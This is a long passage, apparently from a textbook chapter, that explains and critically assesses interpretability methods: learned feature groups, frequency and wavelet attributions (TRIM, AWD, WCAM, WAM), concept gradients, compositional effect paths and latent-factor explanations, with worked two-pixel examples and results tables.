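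That comparison favours Sum-of-Parts because it can use up to 20 groups, which together may cover the whole image. Its accuracy stopped improving at five groups. With two groups, its error rate was roughly 0.33, which is six percentage points higher than with five and also higher than the SHAP baseline's. On a reading task with a language model as the backbone, its error rate was 0.366, the same as that of a baseline that used RISE.

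The groups matched objects fairly well. Their overlap with the object outlines (the shared area divided by the total area the two cover) was 0.630, compared with 0.511 for the next best method. Objects made up 64.9% of the groups for correct predictions and 57.3% for incorrect ones. This might mean that relying on the background causes errors, but small or partly hidden objects could also explain both the lower share and the errors.

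### Can the masks give away the answer?

A group generator takes the whole image as input, so it could encode the class in its choice of patches. If it always selected patches on the left for dogs and on the right for cats, their content wouldn't matter, and the explanation would be worthless. To test for this, You et al. trained a separate network, called a probe, to predict the label from the masks alone. Its accuracy was 0.10% for Sum-of-Parts, which is no better than chance, and 13.40% for one gradient-based baseline.

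The higher figure doesn't prove that the baseline's masks are misleading. A mask that follows the outline of a giraffe reveals that the image shows a giraffe, even if the classifier uses only the pixels inside it. It is surprising that the Sum-of-Parts masks reveal nothing, given how well they overlap with objects, and the probe may have failed to learn from them. A frozen backbone also gives some protection, because it can't learn a code from the masks during training.

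### Voids and clusters

You and colleagues also applied Sum-of-Parts to simulated maps of the distribution of matter in the universe. From each map, the network predicts Ωₘ, the average density of matter relative to the total energy density, and σ₈, which describes how unevenly matter is distributed. Cosmologists want to know which structures in the maps allow these predictions. The two main candidates are voids, large regions with less matter than average, and clusters, small regions where the density is more than three standard deviations above the average.

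Groups that corresponded to voids had an average weight of 50.7% in predictions of Ωₘ and 41.5% in predictions of σ₈. For clusters, the averages were 34.0% and 28.5%. Many void groups had a weight of 100%, so the prediction relied on them alone. The greater weight of voids agrees with an earlier study, which found that voids were the most important structures in maps with little noise.

The system found these groups without labels for voids or clusters, yet cosmologists could interpret them, which is good evidence that learned groups can be meaningful. It is weaker evidence about cosmology, because the weights describe one network trained on simulations, and that network was less accurate than its backbone, with a mean squared error of 0.025 instead of 0.009. The comparison between voids and clusters is also uneven, because at most 10% of the values in any map can lie more than three standard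 deviations above their mean. A group covering 20% of the map could therefore never consist entirely of clusters, but it could easily consist entirely of voids.

### Selecting regions for each image

In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) train a classifier that receives only some regions of each image. Their method divides the image into about 100 SLIC superpixels, and a selector network gives each one a probability of being visible. The rest are painted black. They argue that selecting single pixels doesn't work, because an evenly spaced mask can hide 80% of the pixels and leave the picture recognisable.

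The two networks train together. If the expected visible share of the image, p, exceeds a limit τ, the loss increases by a multiple of −log(1 − p). The limit varies at random during training, so the networks learn to work with any value. For a new image, the method starts with a low limit and raises it until the classifier is confident enough in some class. The visible region may range from a small part of the object in an easy image to most of the scene in a difficult one.

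The table shows accuracy on four sets of photographs and the approximate share of the image that was visible. The last column is for a classifier that sees an evenly spaced selection of pixels.

| Dataset | Visible share | Full image | Selected regions | Evenly spaced pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 95.8% | 94.5% | 94.6% |
| COCO-10 | 40% | 89.4% | 89.5% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-9 | 30% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
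| ImageNet | 50% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 70.7% |

Accuracy alone is a weak measure of the quality of the selection, since the evenly spaced pixels do about as well, so Vandenhirtz and Vogt also measured the share of the visible area that lay on the object. On ImageNet-9, the share was 69%, compared with 64% for the best alternative and 39% for a random selection. Requiring less confidence raised the share to 78% and halved the visible area, but accuracy fell to 87.1%.

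A more convincing test used objects pasted into unrelated scenes, so that only the object or only the scene could predict the label. When the label was the object, 83% of the visible area lay on it, although objects covered 23% of the image. When the label was the scene, 98% of the visible area lay outside the object. A competing method that dims pixels did about as well on this test.

Replacing SLIC with a watershed algorithm changed accuracy by about half a percentage point and the share on the object by less than two points. This is compatible with the results for LIME, because here the classifier can adapt to the regions during training, and dataset averages can stay the same while the explanations of individual images change. The selector also sees the whole image and trains together with the classifier, so the mask is more likely to contain hidden messages than with a frozen backbone.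 A probe like the one for Sum-of-Parts would be a useful check for them.

### Do the groups match expert concepts?

Experts can group genes or survey questions once for a whole dataset, but each photograph needs its own segmentation. *LIMEcraft* (2021) recommends that a domain expert help with this, because automatic superpixels can combine different objects and are sensitive to noise.

Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, test whether automatic methods find the groups that experts use. Their benchmark includes surgical images, chest X-rays, maps of matter in the universe, measurements of exploding stars and two kinds of text. For the surgical images and X-rays, the score of a group g is its overlap with the best-matching expert group g*:

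A(g) = max over g* of |g ∩ g*| / |g ∪ g*|

Each pixel then gets the average score of the groups that contain it, or zero if no group does, and the final score is the average over all pixels. *T-FIX* (2025) extends the approach to explanations written as text.

| Groups | Surgical images | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one group | 0.465 | 0.215 |
| Patches | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| Quickshift | 0.266 | 0.342 |
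| Watershed | 0.281 | 0.145 |
| SAM | 0.364 | 0.315 |
| Archipelago | 0.327 | 0.215 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods match expert knowledge poorly. For the surgical images, none of the methods did better than leaving the image undivided, but this is partly because the measure is flawed. Suppose the liver fills 46% of an image and is the only organ the experts marked. If the image is left undivided, its overlap with the liver is 0.46, so every pixel scores 0.46. If the liver is outlined perfectly, the pixels inside the outline score 1 and the rest score 0, so the average is also 0.46. The measure therefore can't distinguish a perfect outline from an undivided image.

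A different problem with the X-ray results is that the "expert" outlines of organs came from a pretrained network. On the maps of matter, almost every method, including random groups, scored about 0.55. The benchmark still shows that no single segmentation is best everywhere, since SAM beat Quickshift on the surgical images and lost to it on the X-rays.

### Regions for people or for the model?

A segmentation that looks right to people may split a feature that the model uses. For example, a classifier might recognise a dog by the contrast between its fur and the lawn behind it. The useful pixels would then lie on both sides of the dog's outline, and a good segmentation model would separate them. Removing either side would destroy the contrast, so LIME would assign importance to both the dog and the background, and a user might wrongly conclude that the classifier needs to see a lawn. A strong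 interaction between two neighbouring regions can be a sign that the boundary is in the wrong place, although two complete objects can also interact.

Expert knowledge doesn't remove this risk. Text boxes exposed the identification codes because the shortcut happened to be text, but they would have missed a shadow that one scanner leaves in the margin. Someone explaining an existing model should therefore try several segmentations, including a plain grid, and be cautious about any conclusion that depends on only one of them.

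Learned groups avoid the mismatch, but only in a model that makes its predictions from them. In Sum-of-Parts, predicting this way nearly tripled the error rate on photographs. The method of Vandenhirtz and Vogt loses much less accuracy, partly because it learns only which superpixels to show and trains the classifier to work with them. Neither method guarantees groups that people can name. For example, a group of scattered patches may be exactly what the model uses, but a doctor may learn nothing about the scan from seeing them.

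Some properties of an image aren't confined to one region. If a classifier relies on fine texture or overall sharpness across the whole photograph, every region contains a little of the evidence, and removing one region changes much more than its texture.

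## How can importance be given to a frequency or another function of the pixels?

One can measure how much a classifier relies on texture by describing the image with numbers other than its pixel values, such as the strengths of its fine and coarse patterns, and giving each number an importance score.

### Changing the coordinates

Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, call their method for doing this TRIM. It starts with a transform T that turns the pixels x into new coordinates s = T(x). If T is invertible, T⁻¹ recovers the pixels from s, and the function

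f′(s) = f(T⁻¹(s))

gives the same output as f but has the new coordinates as its inputs. Any method that explains single predictions, such as LIME or integrated gradients, can then score the coordinates of s, alone or in groups. The model needs no retraining and still receives pixels.

A two-pixel image shows the difference this makes. Let f = (x₁ − x₂)², which measures contrast, and let the image be (5, 3), so the output is 4. The new coordinates are s₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and s₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The table shows how the output changes when we set one pixel or one new coordinate to zero.

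| Change | Resulting pixels | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 3) | 4 |
| x₁ = 0 | (0, 3) | 9 |
| x₂ = 0 | (5, 0) | 25 |
| s₁ = 0 | (1, −1) | 4 |
| s₂ = 0 | (4, 4) | 0 |

Removing either pixel raises the output, as if both pixels lowered it. With a baseline of zeros, the pixels' Shapley values are 10 and −6, and integrated gradients gives the same scores. These add up to 4, but they don't show that the model responds only to contrast. In the new coordinates, f′ = 2s₂², so s₁ gets a score of 0 and s₂ gets 4.

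Choosing a replacement value is still a problem in the new coordinates. Setting s₁ to zero produces a pixel with a brightness of −1, which no photograph contains. This doesn't affect the simple model here, but it might affect a deep network.

The sum and difference are the two-pixel case of the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of striped waves. Fine texture consists of high-frequency waves, which have narrow stripes, and broad shapes consist mostly of low-frequency waves. Unlike a pixel, a frequency has the same meaning in every image, so one can average its scores over a dataset without aligning the images.

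Singh and colleagues mostly combine TRIM with contextual decomposition, the rule from the hockey player example. It splits every value in a network into the group's part β and the remainder γ. To score a band of frequencies, they set all other frequencies to zero and invert the transform to get a filtered image x′. They then start the decomposition with β = x′ and γ = x − x′.

When the transform is invertible, TRIM is as accurate as the attribution method it uses. The researchers compared four attribution methods on 500 simulated datasets. In each dataset, a case's label depended on whether one randomly chosen frequency was above its median. A small network learned the labels, and each method had to give the chosen frequency the highest score. Contextual decomposition failed in 0.4% of the datasets, DeepLIFT in 3.6%, SHAP in 4.0% and integrated gradients in 4.2%. The task was easy, since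 only one coordinate mattered and every method received the right transform.

### Transforms that lose information

Some useful transforms can't be inverted exactly. One converts an article's word counts into a mix of topics, which are sets of words that tend to occur together. Two articles can have the same mix of topics but different word counts, so the topics alone don't determine the word counts. Singh and colleagues scored topics to explain a network that uses word counts to classify news articles as real or fake, with 94.8% accuracy. The topic that contributed most to "fake" on average included the words "clinton" and "emails".

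The solution is to keep the residual, the part of the input that the transform loses. Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, write it as

f′(s) = f(T⁻¹(s) + r), where r = x − T⁻¹(T(x))

Here T⁻¹ is an approximate inverse, and r stays fixed while s changes. For example, suppose we keep only the difference s₂ of the two pixels. The closest approximate inverse gives (1, −1), so the residual r is (4, 4). Adding r to (1, −1) restores the original image, (5, 3).

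Without the residual, the explanation would describe the model's behaviour at the wrong point. For example, the model x₁x₂ outputs 15 at (5, 3) but −1 at (1, −1). *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) warns that, without the residual, gradients may be computed at inputs unlike any in the data.

The residual gets no score. In the same model, setting s₂ to zero while keeping the residual gives (4, 4) and an output of 16, so s₂ gets a score of −1. The remaining 16 comes from the average brightness, which the explanation leaves out.

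### Which frequencies does a cosmology network use?

Singh and colleagues developed TRIM for a problem in cosmology. Matter bends the light from galaxies behind it, and cosmologists use the distortions to map the matter. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on 100,000 simulated maps to predict Ωₘ, the same measure of matter density as in the study of voids and clusters. It reached an R² of 0.92 on 10,000 test maps. Cosmologists traditionally summarise such maps by the strength of their fluctuations at each frequency, so the researchers scored the importance of frequency bands.

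They measured frequency by the multipole ℓ, where a wave with multipole ℓ repeats every 360/ℓ degrees. Each band covered a range of 2,700 in ℓ. The contribution to the prediction peaked near ℓ = 10,000 and fell at higher frequencies. The peak was stronger in maps with a higher Ωₘ. The researchers connect the peak to galaxy clusters, which are about the right size and very sensitive to Ωₘ. At low Ωₘ, no single scale dominated, which suggests that the network used other information there.

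A network trained on simulations may learn their errors instead of physics. These simulations lose detail at high frequencies because their resolution is limited. The peak lies below the frequencies where this happens. It also lies above the lowest frequencies, whose strength varies a lot by chance because a single map contains few such long waves. The researchers conclude that the network concentrates on the most informative part of the spectrum.

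The position of the peak is fairly weak evidence against artefacts, because a simulation can also have errors below its resolution limit. The peak is also close to the highest frequency that the maps' pixels can represent. A wave at ℓ = 10,000 repeats every 2.2 arcminutes, or 2.7 pixels. Along a row or column, the pixel grid can't represent waves shorter than two pixels, which corresponds to ℓ = 13,500. Part of the decline above the peak may therefore come from the grid.

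The simulations all had the same resolution, and a better test would compare several resolutions. The maps also came from only ten simulated universes, so the network may partly have learned to recognise each universe instead of measuring its density.

### Learning the transform

A Fourier coefficient describes a wave that fills the whole image. A wavelet coefficient, like those used earlier for sensor curves, describes a short wave at one place, so it has both a scale and a position.

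The Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, repeats the sums and differences from the two-pixel example. For a row of four pixels, (5, 3, 2, 2), the two pairs have scaled sums of 5.66 and 2.83 and scaled differences of 1.41 and 0. Applying the same step to the two sums gives a scaled sum of 6 and a scaled difference of 2. The four coefficients are 6 for the overall brightness, 2 for the contrast between the left and right halves, and 1.41 and 0 for the contrast within each pair. Other wavelets replace the sums and differences with longer weighted sums, whose weights form two filters, h and g.

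Adaptive wavelet distillation (AWD) learns these filters from a trained network. Ha and colleagues minimise a loss with three parts:

1. The reconstruction error, which makes sure that the transform can be inverted.
2. A penalty that keeps the filters close to a valid wavelet and favours small coefficients.
3. The sum of the absolute TRIM scores of all coefficients, multiplied by a constant that the user chooses.

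The third part favours a transform in which the network depends on few coefficients. AWD uses gradients as its TRIM scores. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is (4, −4) in the pixels, where the absolute values add up to 8, and (0, 5.66) in the new coordinates, where they add up to 5.66. The penalty is therefore lower for the coordinates that isolate the contrast.

In a simulation, the outcome depended on a few coefficients of a known wavelet. AWD came close to recovering this wavelet from three different starting points. However, Ha and colleagues chose the weights of the penalties to minimise the distance to the right answer, which wouldn't be possible with real data.

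They then used the learned wavelets to build simple models for two scientific problems. The first concerns how cells take in molecules through pits coated with the protein clathrin. The model uses 40 measurements of clathrin over time to predict the level of auxilin, a protein that arrives only if the uptake succeeds. It is a linear model of 30 numbers, the six largest wavelet coefficients at each of five scales. The second problem is to predict Ωₘ from the cosmology maps, which the model does by using the learned filters to find and count peaks.

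The table compares these models with versions that use a standard wavelet and with the original networks, which are an LSTM for the cell data and the ResNet-18 for the maps. Higher R² and lower error are better.

| Model | Cell data, R² | Ωₘ, root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wavelet | 0.197 | 0.0157 |
| Learned wavelet without the TRIM penalty | 0.231 | – |
| Original network | 0.237 | 0.0116 |
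| AWD | about 0.26 | 0.0103 |

The second row, which Singh and colleagues added later, shows that about half the improvement over the standard wavelet came from adapting the wavelet to the data, and the rest from the network's attributions.

On the cell data, the learned wavelet responds to a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop. This matches what biologists know about successful uptake, in which a pit grows and then quickly disassembles. The wavelet model is more than 200 times faster than the LSTM, although neither explains much more than a quarter of the variance.

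These results show that a network's attributions can help build a better simple model. They are weaker evidence about how the network itself works. The AWD models predict better than the networks, so they aren't exact copies, and comparing their predictions with the true outcomes doesn't measure how closely they follow the networks' predictions.

The cosmology filters pick out small, dense peaks, which fits the earlier suggestion that the network uses galaxy clusters. But Sum-of-Parts gave voids more weight than clusters when predicting the same quantity. The studies used different networks, so both results could be correct. TRIM's frequency scores can't show whether a network relies more on clusters or voids, because fine structure near ℓ = 10,000 could lie inside either.

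### Masking wavelet coefficients

The Wavelet sCale Attribution Method (WCAM), which Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023) describe in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*, scores positions and scales together. It has four steps:

1. Compute the wavelet transform of the image and divide it into a grid of 28 by 28 regions. Each region covers coefficients of neighbouring positions, usually at one scale.
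2. Multiply each region by a number from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the possible masks more evenly than random numbers would.
3. Invert the transform and run the classifier on the resulting image.
4. Repeat with many masks and estimate how much of the variation in the output involves each region.

The last step estimates the total Sobol index, a quantity that also appeared in the discussion of conditional permutation. For region k, the estimate is

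Sₖ = Σ ( f(Aⱼ) − f(Cⱼ) )² / (2N·V)

where Aⱼ and Cⱼ are two versions of the image whose masks differ only in region k, N is the number of such pairs, and V is the variance of the output over the masks. The index includes the region's own effect and all its interactions.

In the two-pixel example, with mask values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exact indices are 0.84 and 0.45 for the pixels, and 0 and 1 for the new coordinates. The pixels' indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. A Sobol index is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a region supports the class or counts against it.

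In a photograph of a fox, WCAM found that the ear mattered both for details of one to two pixels, such as the fur, and for details of two to four pixels, which show the ear's shape. The hind leg mattered only for details of four to eight pixels, so the classifier seemed to use its outline but not its fur. An ordinary heat map would highlight both places without showing which scales mattered.

The method is slow because it runs the classifier 8 × (784 + 2) = 6,288 times for each image. This assumes eight samples per region, which Kasmi and colleagues found were enough for consistent maps.

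They compared WCAM with other methods on 100 photographs by measuring how well the scores of a set of features predict the drop in output when those features are removed. WCAM had the highest correlation for three of four networks, but at only 0.19 to 0.20. When they summed its scores over all scales to get an ordinary map of the image, the correlations fell to between −0.04 and 0.02.

The choice of domain may explain much of WCAM's advantage. In a deletion test on ResNet-50, where lower is better, WCAM scored 0.017 in the wavelet domain but 0.221 when its explanation was converted to a map of the image. Removing one coarse wavelet coefficient changes far more of the picture than removing one pixel, so a better score in the wavelet domain does not by itself show that the method describes the classifier more accurately.

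### Gradients of wavelet coefficients

A faster option is to use gradients. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), which works for sounds, images and three-dimensional volumes. Its basic version computes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to every wavelet coefficient in a single backward pass.

For an orthonormal wavelet transform such as the Haar transform, this gradient is the wavelet transform of the pixel gradient. In the two-pixel example, transforming (4, −4) gives (0, 5.66). The basic version of WAM therefore contains the same information as a pixel gradient, arranged by scale and position.

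The two versions used in practice produce smoother explanations. WAM-SG averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input, while WAM-IG applies integrated gradients to the wavelet coefficients. The scores of WAM-IG add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. The wavelet does not have to be smooth for this to hold, because every discrete wavelet transform and its inverse are linear. Kasmi and colleagues claim that it does, which would exclude the Haar wavelet, but the two-pixel scores of 0 and 4 use the Haar wavelet and add up to the output.

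The tests of WAM used 400 sound recordings, 1,000 photographs and 298 medical volumes showing adrenal glands. The table gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better). SmoothGrad averages pixel gradients over noisy copies, and GradCAM uses the gradients of a late layer of the network.

| Method | Audio | Images | Volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | 0.220 / 0.154 | 0.148 / 0.140 | 0.751 / 0.742 |
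| SmoothGrad | 0.251 / 0.067 | 0.129 / 0.119 | 0.680 / 0.731 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.267 / 0.047 | 0.113 / 0.113 | 0.666 / 0.743 |
| GradCAM | 0.274 / 0.201 | 0.364 / 0.303 | 0.689 / 0.744 |
| WAM-SG | 0.449 / 0.252 | 0.419 / 0.097 | 0.718 / 0.648 |
| WAM-IG | 0.436 / 0.260 | 0.447 / 0.049 | 0.719 / 0.621 |

The results for images clearly favour WAM. On audio, it had the best insertion scores but the worst deletion scores. On volumes, it had the best deletion scores, but the plain gradient did better at insertion. Kasmi and colleagues nevertheless state that WAM outperformed all other methods on both tests for volumes. The results also depend on the network. When they explained a ResNet instead of a transformer on the same type of volumes, WAM-IG's insertion score was only 0.404 and its deletion score was 0.631.

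For images and volumes, three different wavelets gave the same insertion and deletion scores to eight decimal places, so the test may not have depended on the chosen wavelet. Different wavelets have different coefficients and therefore different gradients, so their scores should differ at least slightly. Kasmi and colleagues attribute the agreement to all three wavelets reconstructing the image exactly, but the pixels also reconstruct it exactly and give quite different scores.

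WCAM and WAM can also show which scales a network relies on overall. WAM-IG showed that a normally trained ResNet used fine scales more than versions trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. WCAM gave a similar result, and both results match those of earlier studies that removed frequencies from the images. WAM needs no such experiments, because one can add up its scores at each scale.

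The scores for scales are only partly a result of training. Kasmi and colleagues note that even a network with random weights tends to favour coarse scales. A high score for coarse scales might reflect the network's design, or the large coarse coefficients of natural images, so comparing networks is more informative than looking at one network's scores alone.

### Linear combinations of columns in a table

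New coordinates are also useful for tables, where a group may contain hundreds of inputs. Au and colleagues introduced the combined features effect plot along with their measures of group importance. The plot shows how a model's prediction varies with a weighted sum of a few inputs from the group.

The first step is to choose the weights. Au and colleagues use a sparse, supervised version of principal component analysis, which finds a weighted sum that depends strongly on the outcome, even if the relationship is curved. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the weighted sum that varies most in the data, which may have little to do with the outcome.

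The second step is to calculate an average prediction for each case in the data. One copies the case's values for the whole group into every row of the table, leaves the other columns unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. If the predictions for a six-row table are 0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.5. The plot shows this average on the vertical axis and the case's weighted sum on the horizontal axis.

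The points form a cloud instead of a curve, because cases with the same weighted sum can have different predictions. For the model (x₁ − x₂)², the cases (5, 3) and (4, 4) both have a sum of 8, but their predictions are 4 and 0. If the horizontal axis showed x₁ − x₂ instead, all points would lie on one curve. A wide cloud can mean that the chosen combination misses something the model uses.

This approach doesn't need an inverse transform, since the group's values always come from a real case. An earlier method, totalvis, changes one principal component at a time and converts the result back to the original inputs, which can produce impossible values, such as a fraction for a count.

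Au and colleagues tested the plot on simulated data with 50 inputs, where the outcome depended on a weighted sum of five of them. In 100 samples, the supervised version estimated this sum with a mean squared error of 0.7, compared with 1.9 for an unsupervised version, which gave most weight to inputs that were strongly correlated with each other. They also report that totalvis showed a falling trend instead of a rising one in almost half of the samples, and call this misleading. But reversing the signs of all the weights in a principal component gives an equally valid component and turns a rising line into a falling one, so the direction can only be interpreted together with the weights.

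They then applied the method to the PhoneStudy data. A random forest predicted how conscientious (reliable, orderly and cautious) people were. App usage was the most important group of inputs, and the plot showed higher predictions for people who used weather apps more. The researchers suggest that conscientious people may like to be prepared for bad weather, but they present such findings as hypotheses for further research.

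The weights come from the data, not the model, so if the model has learned a different combination of inputs, the plot may show little of what the model does. Finding the weights from the model's predictions instead of the actual outcomes would come closer to explaining the model.

### Choosing a transform

The user has to choose the transform, or at least the type of transform that AWD can learn, and a poor choice can make a simple model look complicated. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. For the image (5, 3), the pixel scores are 5 and 0, which show that the model uses only the first pixel. In the sum and difference coordinates, the scores are 4 and 1. These are also correct, but they hide the model's reliance on a single pixel and make it look as if it used both brightness and contrast.

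Knowledge of the subject can guide the choice, as it did for the cosmology maps. The type of wavelet also affects how people interpret a score. According to Kasmi and colleagues, Haar wavelets emphasise sharp edges, Daubechies wavelets emphasise smooth patterns and textures, and biorthogonal wavelets emphasise curves and contours. A high score for a Haar coefficient therefore doesn't prove that the network detects edges, because the same part of the image would look like texture in another basis. Kasmi and colleagues consider the importance of a scale at a particular place more reliable, since it shouldn't depend on the type of wavelet.

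There is also a trade-off between frequency and position. If a photograph shows a striped shirt in front of a fence with the same spacing, the same Fourier coefficients describe both, and a score for that frequency can't show which one the classifier uses. Wavelets can separate the shirt from the fence, but each scale covers a wide range of frequencies, with the upper limit about twice the lower one. In the cosmology maps, the finest scale would run from roughly ℓ = 6,750 to 13,500. A wavelet score could show whether the evidence came from a cluster or a void, but it couldn't locate the peak within that range as precisely as TRIM's narrower bands can.

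All these transforms, except those that need a residual, give a complete set of coordinates, so changing one coordinate while keeping the others fixed determines every pixel. A single quantity such as mean brightness doesn't determine the pixels, because many different images have the same mean.

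## What is held fixed when a function of the inputs changes?

Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255, and we want to know how a classifier's output would change if the mean brightness rose by 2. We could make every pixel 2 units brighter, which would be barely visible, or make 100 pixels in one corner 200 units brighter, which would add a bright spot. The classifier may respond very differently to these two images, so besides the change in the mean, we have to specify what happens to everything the mean doesn't determine.

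### Three rules

Let T(x) be the function of interest, such as mean brightness. To compare the model's output at two values of T, we need a rule that connects each value to actual inputs:

- Average over real inputs. Take the average output for cases in the data with the new value of T, and subtract the average output for cases with the old value.
- Make the smallest change. Move each case to the nearest point where T has the new value, and record how the output changes.
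- Follow a specified path. Decide in advance how every input moves as T rises, and apply this to each case.

For example, suppose a bank's model, f = x₁, scores applicants by their salary, x₁, and ignores their investment income, x₂. Total income is T = x₁ + x₂. Both inputs are measured in tens of thousands of dollars above or below their averages. They are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 4. We want the effect of raising T from 0 to 2.

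Suppose a model's output is twice salary, and total income, the sum of salary and investment income, rises by 1. Salary accounts for one fifth of the variance of total income, so people with a total of t have an average salary of t/5, and averaging over the data gives an output increase of 0.4. The smallest change to the inputs raises each by 0.5, so the output rises by 1. The path rule gives 2 if only salary moves and 0 if only investment income moves.

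| Rule | Change in (x₁, x₂) | What stays the same | Change in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the data | (0.4, 1.6) on average | 4x₁ − x₂, on average | 0.4 |
| Smallest change | (1, 1) | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Move only x₁ | (2, 0) | x₂ | 2 |
| Move only x₂ | (0, 2) | x₁ | 0 |

All four numbers are correct answers to different questions. A bank employee who knows only that one applicant's total income is 2 and another's is 0 should expect the model's outputs to differ by 0.4. An applicant about to get a raise of 2 wants the effect of changing only x₁, while one who expects 2 more from investments wants the effect of changing only x₂. The remaining number is the effect of the smallest change to the inputs that produces the new total. Few applicants would ask for that, but the rule requires no data and no choice of path.

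### The smallest change

For smooth functions, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, give a formula for the effect of the smallest change, per unit of T:

(∇T · ∇f) / |∇T|²

Here ∇T and ∇f are the gradients of T and f. In the income example, ∇T = (1, 1) and ∇f = (1, 0), so the effect is 1/2 per unit, or 1 for an increase of 2. For mean brightness, the smallest change adds the same amount to every pixel.

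Bai and colleagues call T a concept. They prove that infinitely many small changes to the inputs have the same effect on T, because one can always add a change that does not affect T. For instance, one could change an object's colour with or without also changing its shape. Their formula leaves out all such additional changes.

Which change is smallest depends on the units. If the bank recorded investment income in thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands, its numbers would be ten times larger, so the same change in investment income would count as larger. The smallest change would then be almost entirely a change in salary, and the output would rise by 1.98 instead of 1. If we measured each input in standard deviations, the output would rise by 0.4, the same as with averaging. This agreement holds more generally for linear functions of normally distributed inputs, provided the distance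 also adjusts for correlations.

A concept often has no formula, so Bai and colleagues train a network to recognise it. The smallest change that raises this network's output could resemble an adversarial attack, with no visible change in the concept. They can also apply their formula to a later layer of the network instead of the pixels, but this changes the units again.

With several concepts, one also has to decide whether to hold the others fixed when one changes. In an example from the same paper, the model is f = x₁ + x₂ and the concepts are A = x₁ and B = x₁ + 0.1x₂. A and B get scores of 1 and about 1.09 when scored separately, but −9 and 10 when scored jointly. A's joint score is negative because raising x₁ by 1 without changing B requires lowering x₂ by 10, which lowers the output by 9. Bai and colleagues prefer separate scores because these agreed better with human-labelled attributes,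 but such agreement can't show which concepts should stay fixed.

### Averages and paths for shares of a whole

When the inputs are shares that add up to 1, such as the proportions of a school's pupils from different ethnic groups, raising one share must lower at least one other, so a rule is needed for how the others change. *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data* (Lundborg and Pfister, 2023) therefore defines effects by a path ψ(z, γ), which starts at the actual shares z when γ = 0 and specifies every share as γ grows. For example, the path for removing a group sets its share to zero and scales up the others in proportion, while the path for increasing diversity moves all shares in a straight line towards equality.

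Their main objection to plain averages is that schools with different levels of diversity also differ in other ways. Suppose a model returns only the share of group 1. Half the schools have group shares of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the other half have (0.1, 0.45, 0.45). If we measure diversity as one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, the two kinds of school score 0.53 and 0.77. The model's output is 0.7 lower for the more diverse schools, so averaging over real schools suggests that diversity greatly reduces the output.

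The result is different along the path towards equal shares. Raising diversity by 0.23 lowers the output by 0.23 for schools where group 1 is the majority and raises it by 0.23 for the others, and the average effect is zero. The difference of 0.7 came from which group was large in which schools. The path separates this from the effect of diversity by holding fixed the direction from each school's shares to equality.

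A path also needs a speed, which determines the units of the effect. Lundborg and Pfister illustrate this with gut bacteria. One can increase a species' share at a constant rate for everyone, or at a rate that corresponds to multiplying the species' abundance. People who have none of the species count toward the average effect only with the constant rate, because any multiple of zero is zero. In such data, a given species is often absent in most people, so the choice can matter a lot.

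Adjusting for the other inputs doesn't avoid the choice of a path, because choosing which inputs to adjust for is the same choice. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, make this adjustment for single inputs. They weight a sample of cases so that the input of interest is no longer related to the others, then estimate its effect on the model's output from the weighted sample. This doesn't work for total income, because people with the same salary and the same investment income also have the same total. Adjusting only for investment income gives an effect of 2, and adjusting only for salary gives 0.

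### Latent factors in images

It would be very hard to specify by hand how each pixel should change as a face ages, so image methods learn a path from data. They use a generative model that represents an image as a few numbers, called latent factors, and can turn these numbers back into an image.

De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data*, compute Shapley values for such factors. For each set S of factors, their method has four steps:

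1. Encode the image to explain and another image drawn at random from the data.
2. Keep the factors in S from the original image and take the rest from the other image.
3. Decode the combined factors into a new image and run the classifier on it.
4. Repeat with many random images and average the outputs to get v(S).

This is marginal replacement applied to factors instead of pixels, so it can produce unlikely combinations if the factors are correlated. It also explains the classifier's output for the decoded image, which may differ from its output for the original. Adding back the lost detail, as TRIM does, wouldn't work well here because if a factor moved an object, the added detail would stay in the object's old position.

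De Mijolla and colleagues tested the method on simple drawings generated from five known factors: shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The model was a rule that counted the white pixels in the top half of the image. As expected, vertical position and size had high importance, and the other three factors had little. In one drawing, a large shape lay entirely in the bottom half. Its position accounted for the count of zero, while its size got a negative score because large shapes usually have more white pixels in the top half. A map of pixel scores couldn't have separated size from shape.

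The method needs a way to turn factors back into images. *Latent SHAP* (2022) addresses cases where one can compute a description from the pixels, for example of a person's appearance, but can't turn the description back into an image. Without an image to run the model on, one needs another way to get an output for the description, such as averaging the model's outputs over real images that fit it.

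### How many decisions can ten attributes change?

A generative model trained without the classifier may leave out details that the classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, which trains an image generator and an encoder together, with a penalty if the classifier's output for a reconstructed image differs from its output for the original. A search then tries each of the generator's coordinates in both directions and selects those that change the classifier's output the most on average. The user can change these coordinates one at a time and see both the new image and the classifier's new output.

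The researchers tested whether changing up to ten attributes could reverse the classifier's decision on 1,000 random images. The table shows the share of decisions that flipped for StylEx and for a version whose generator was trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
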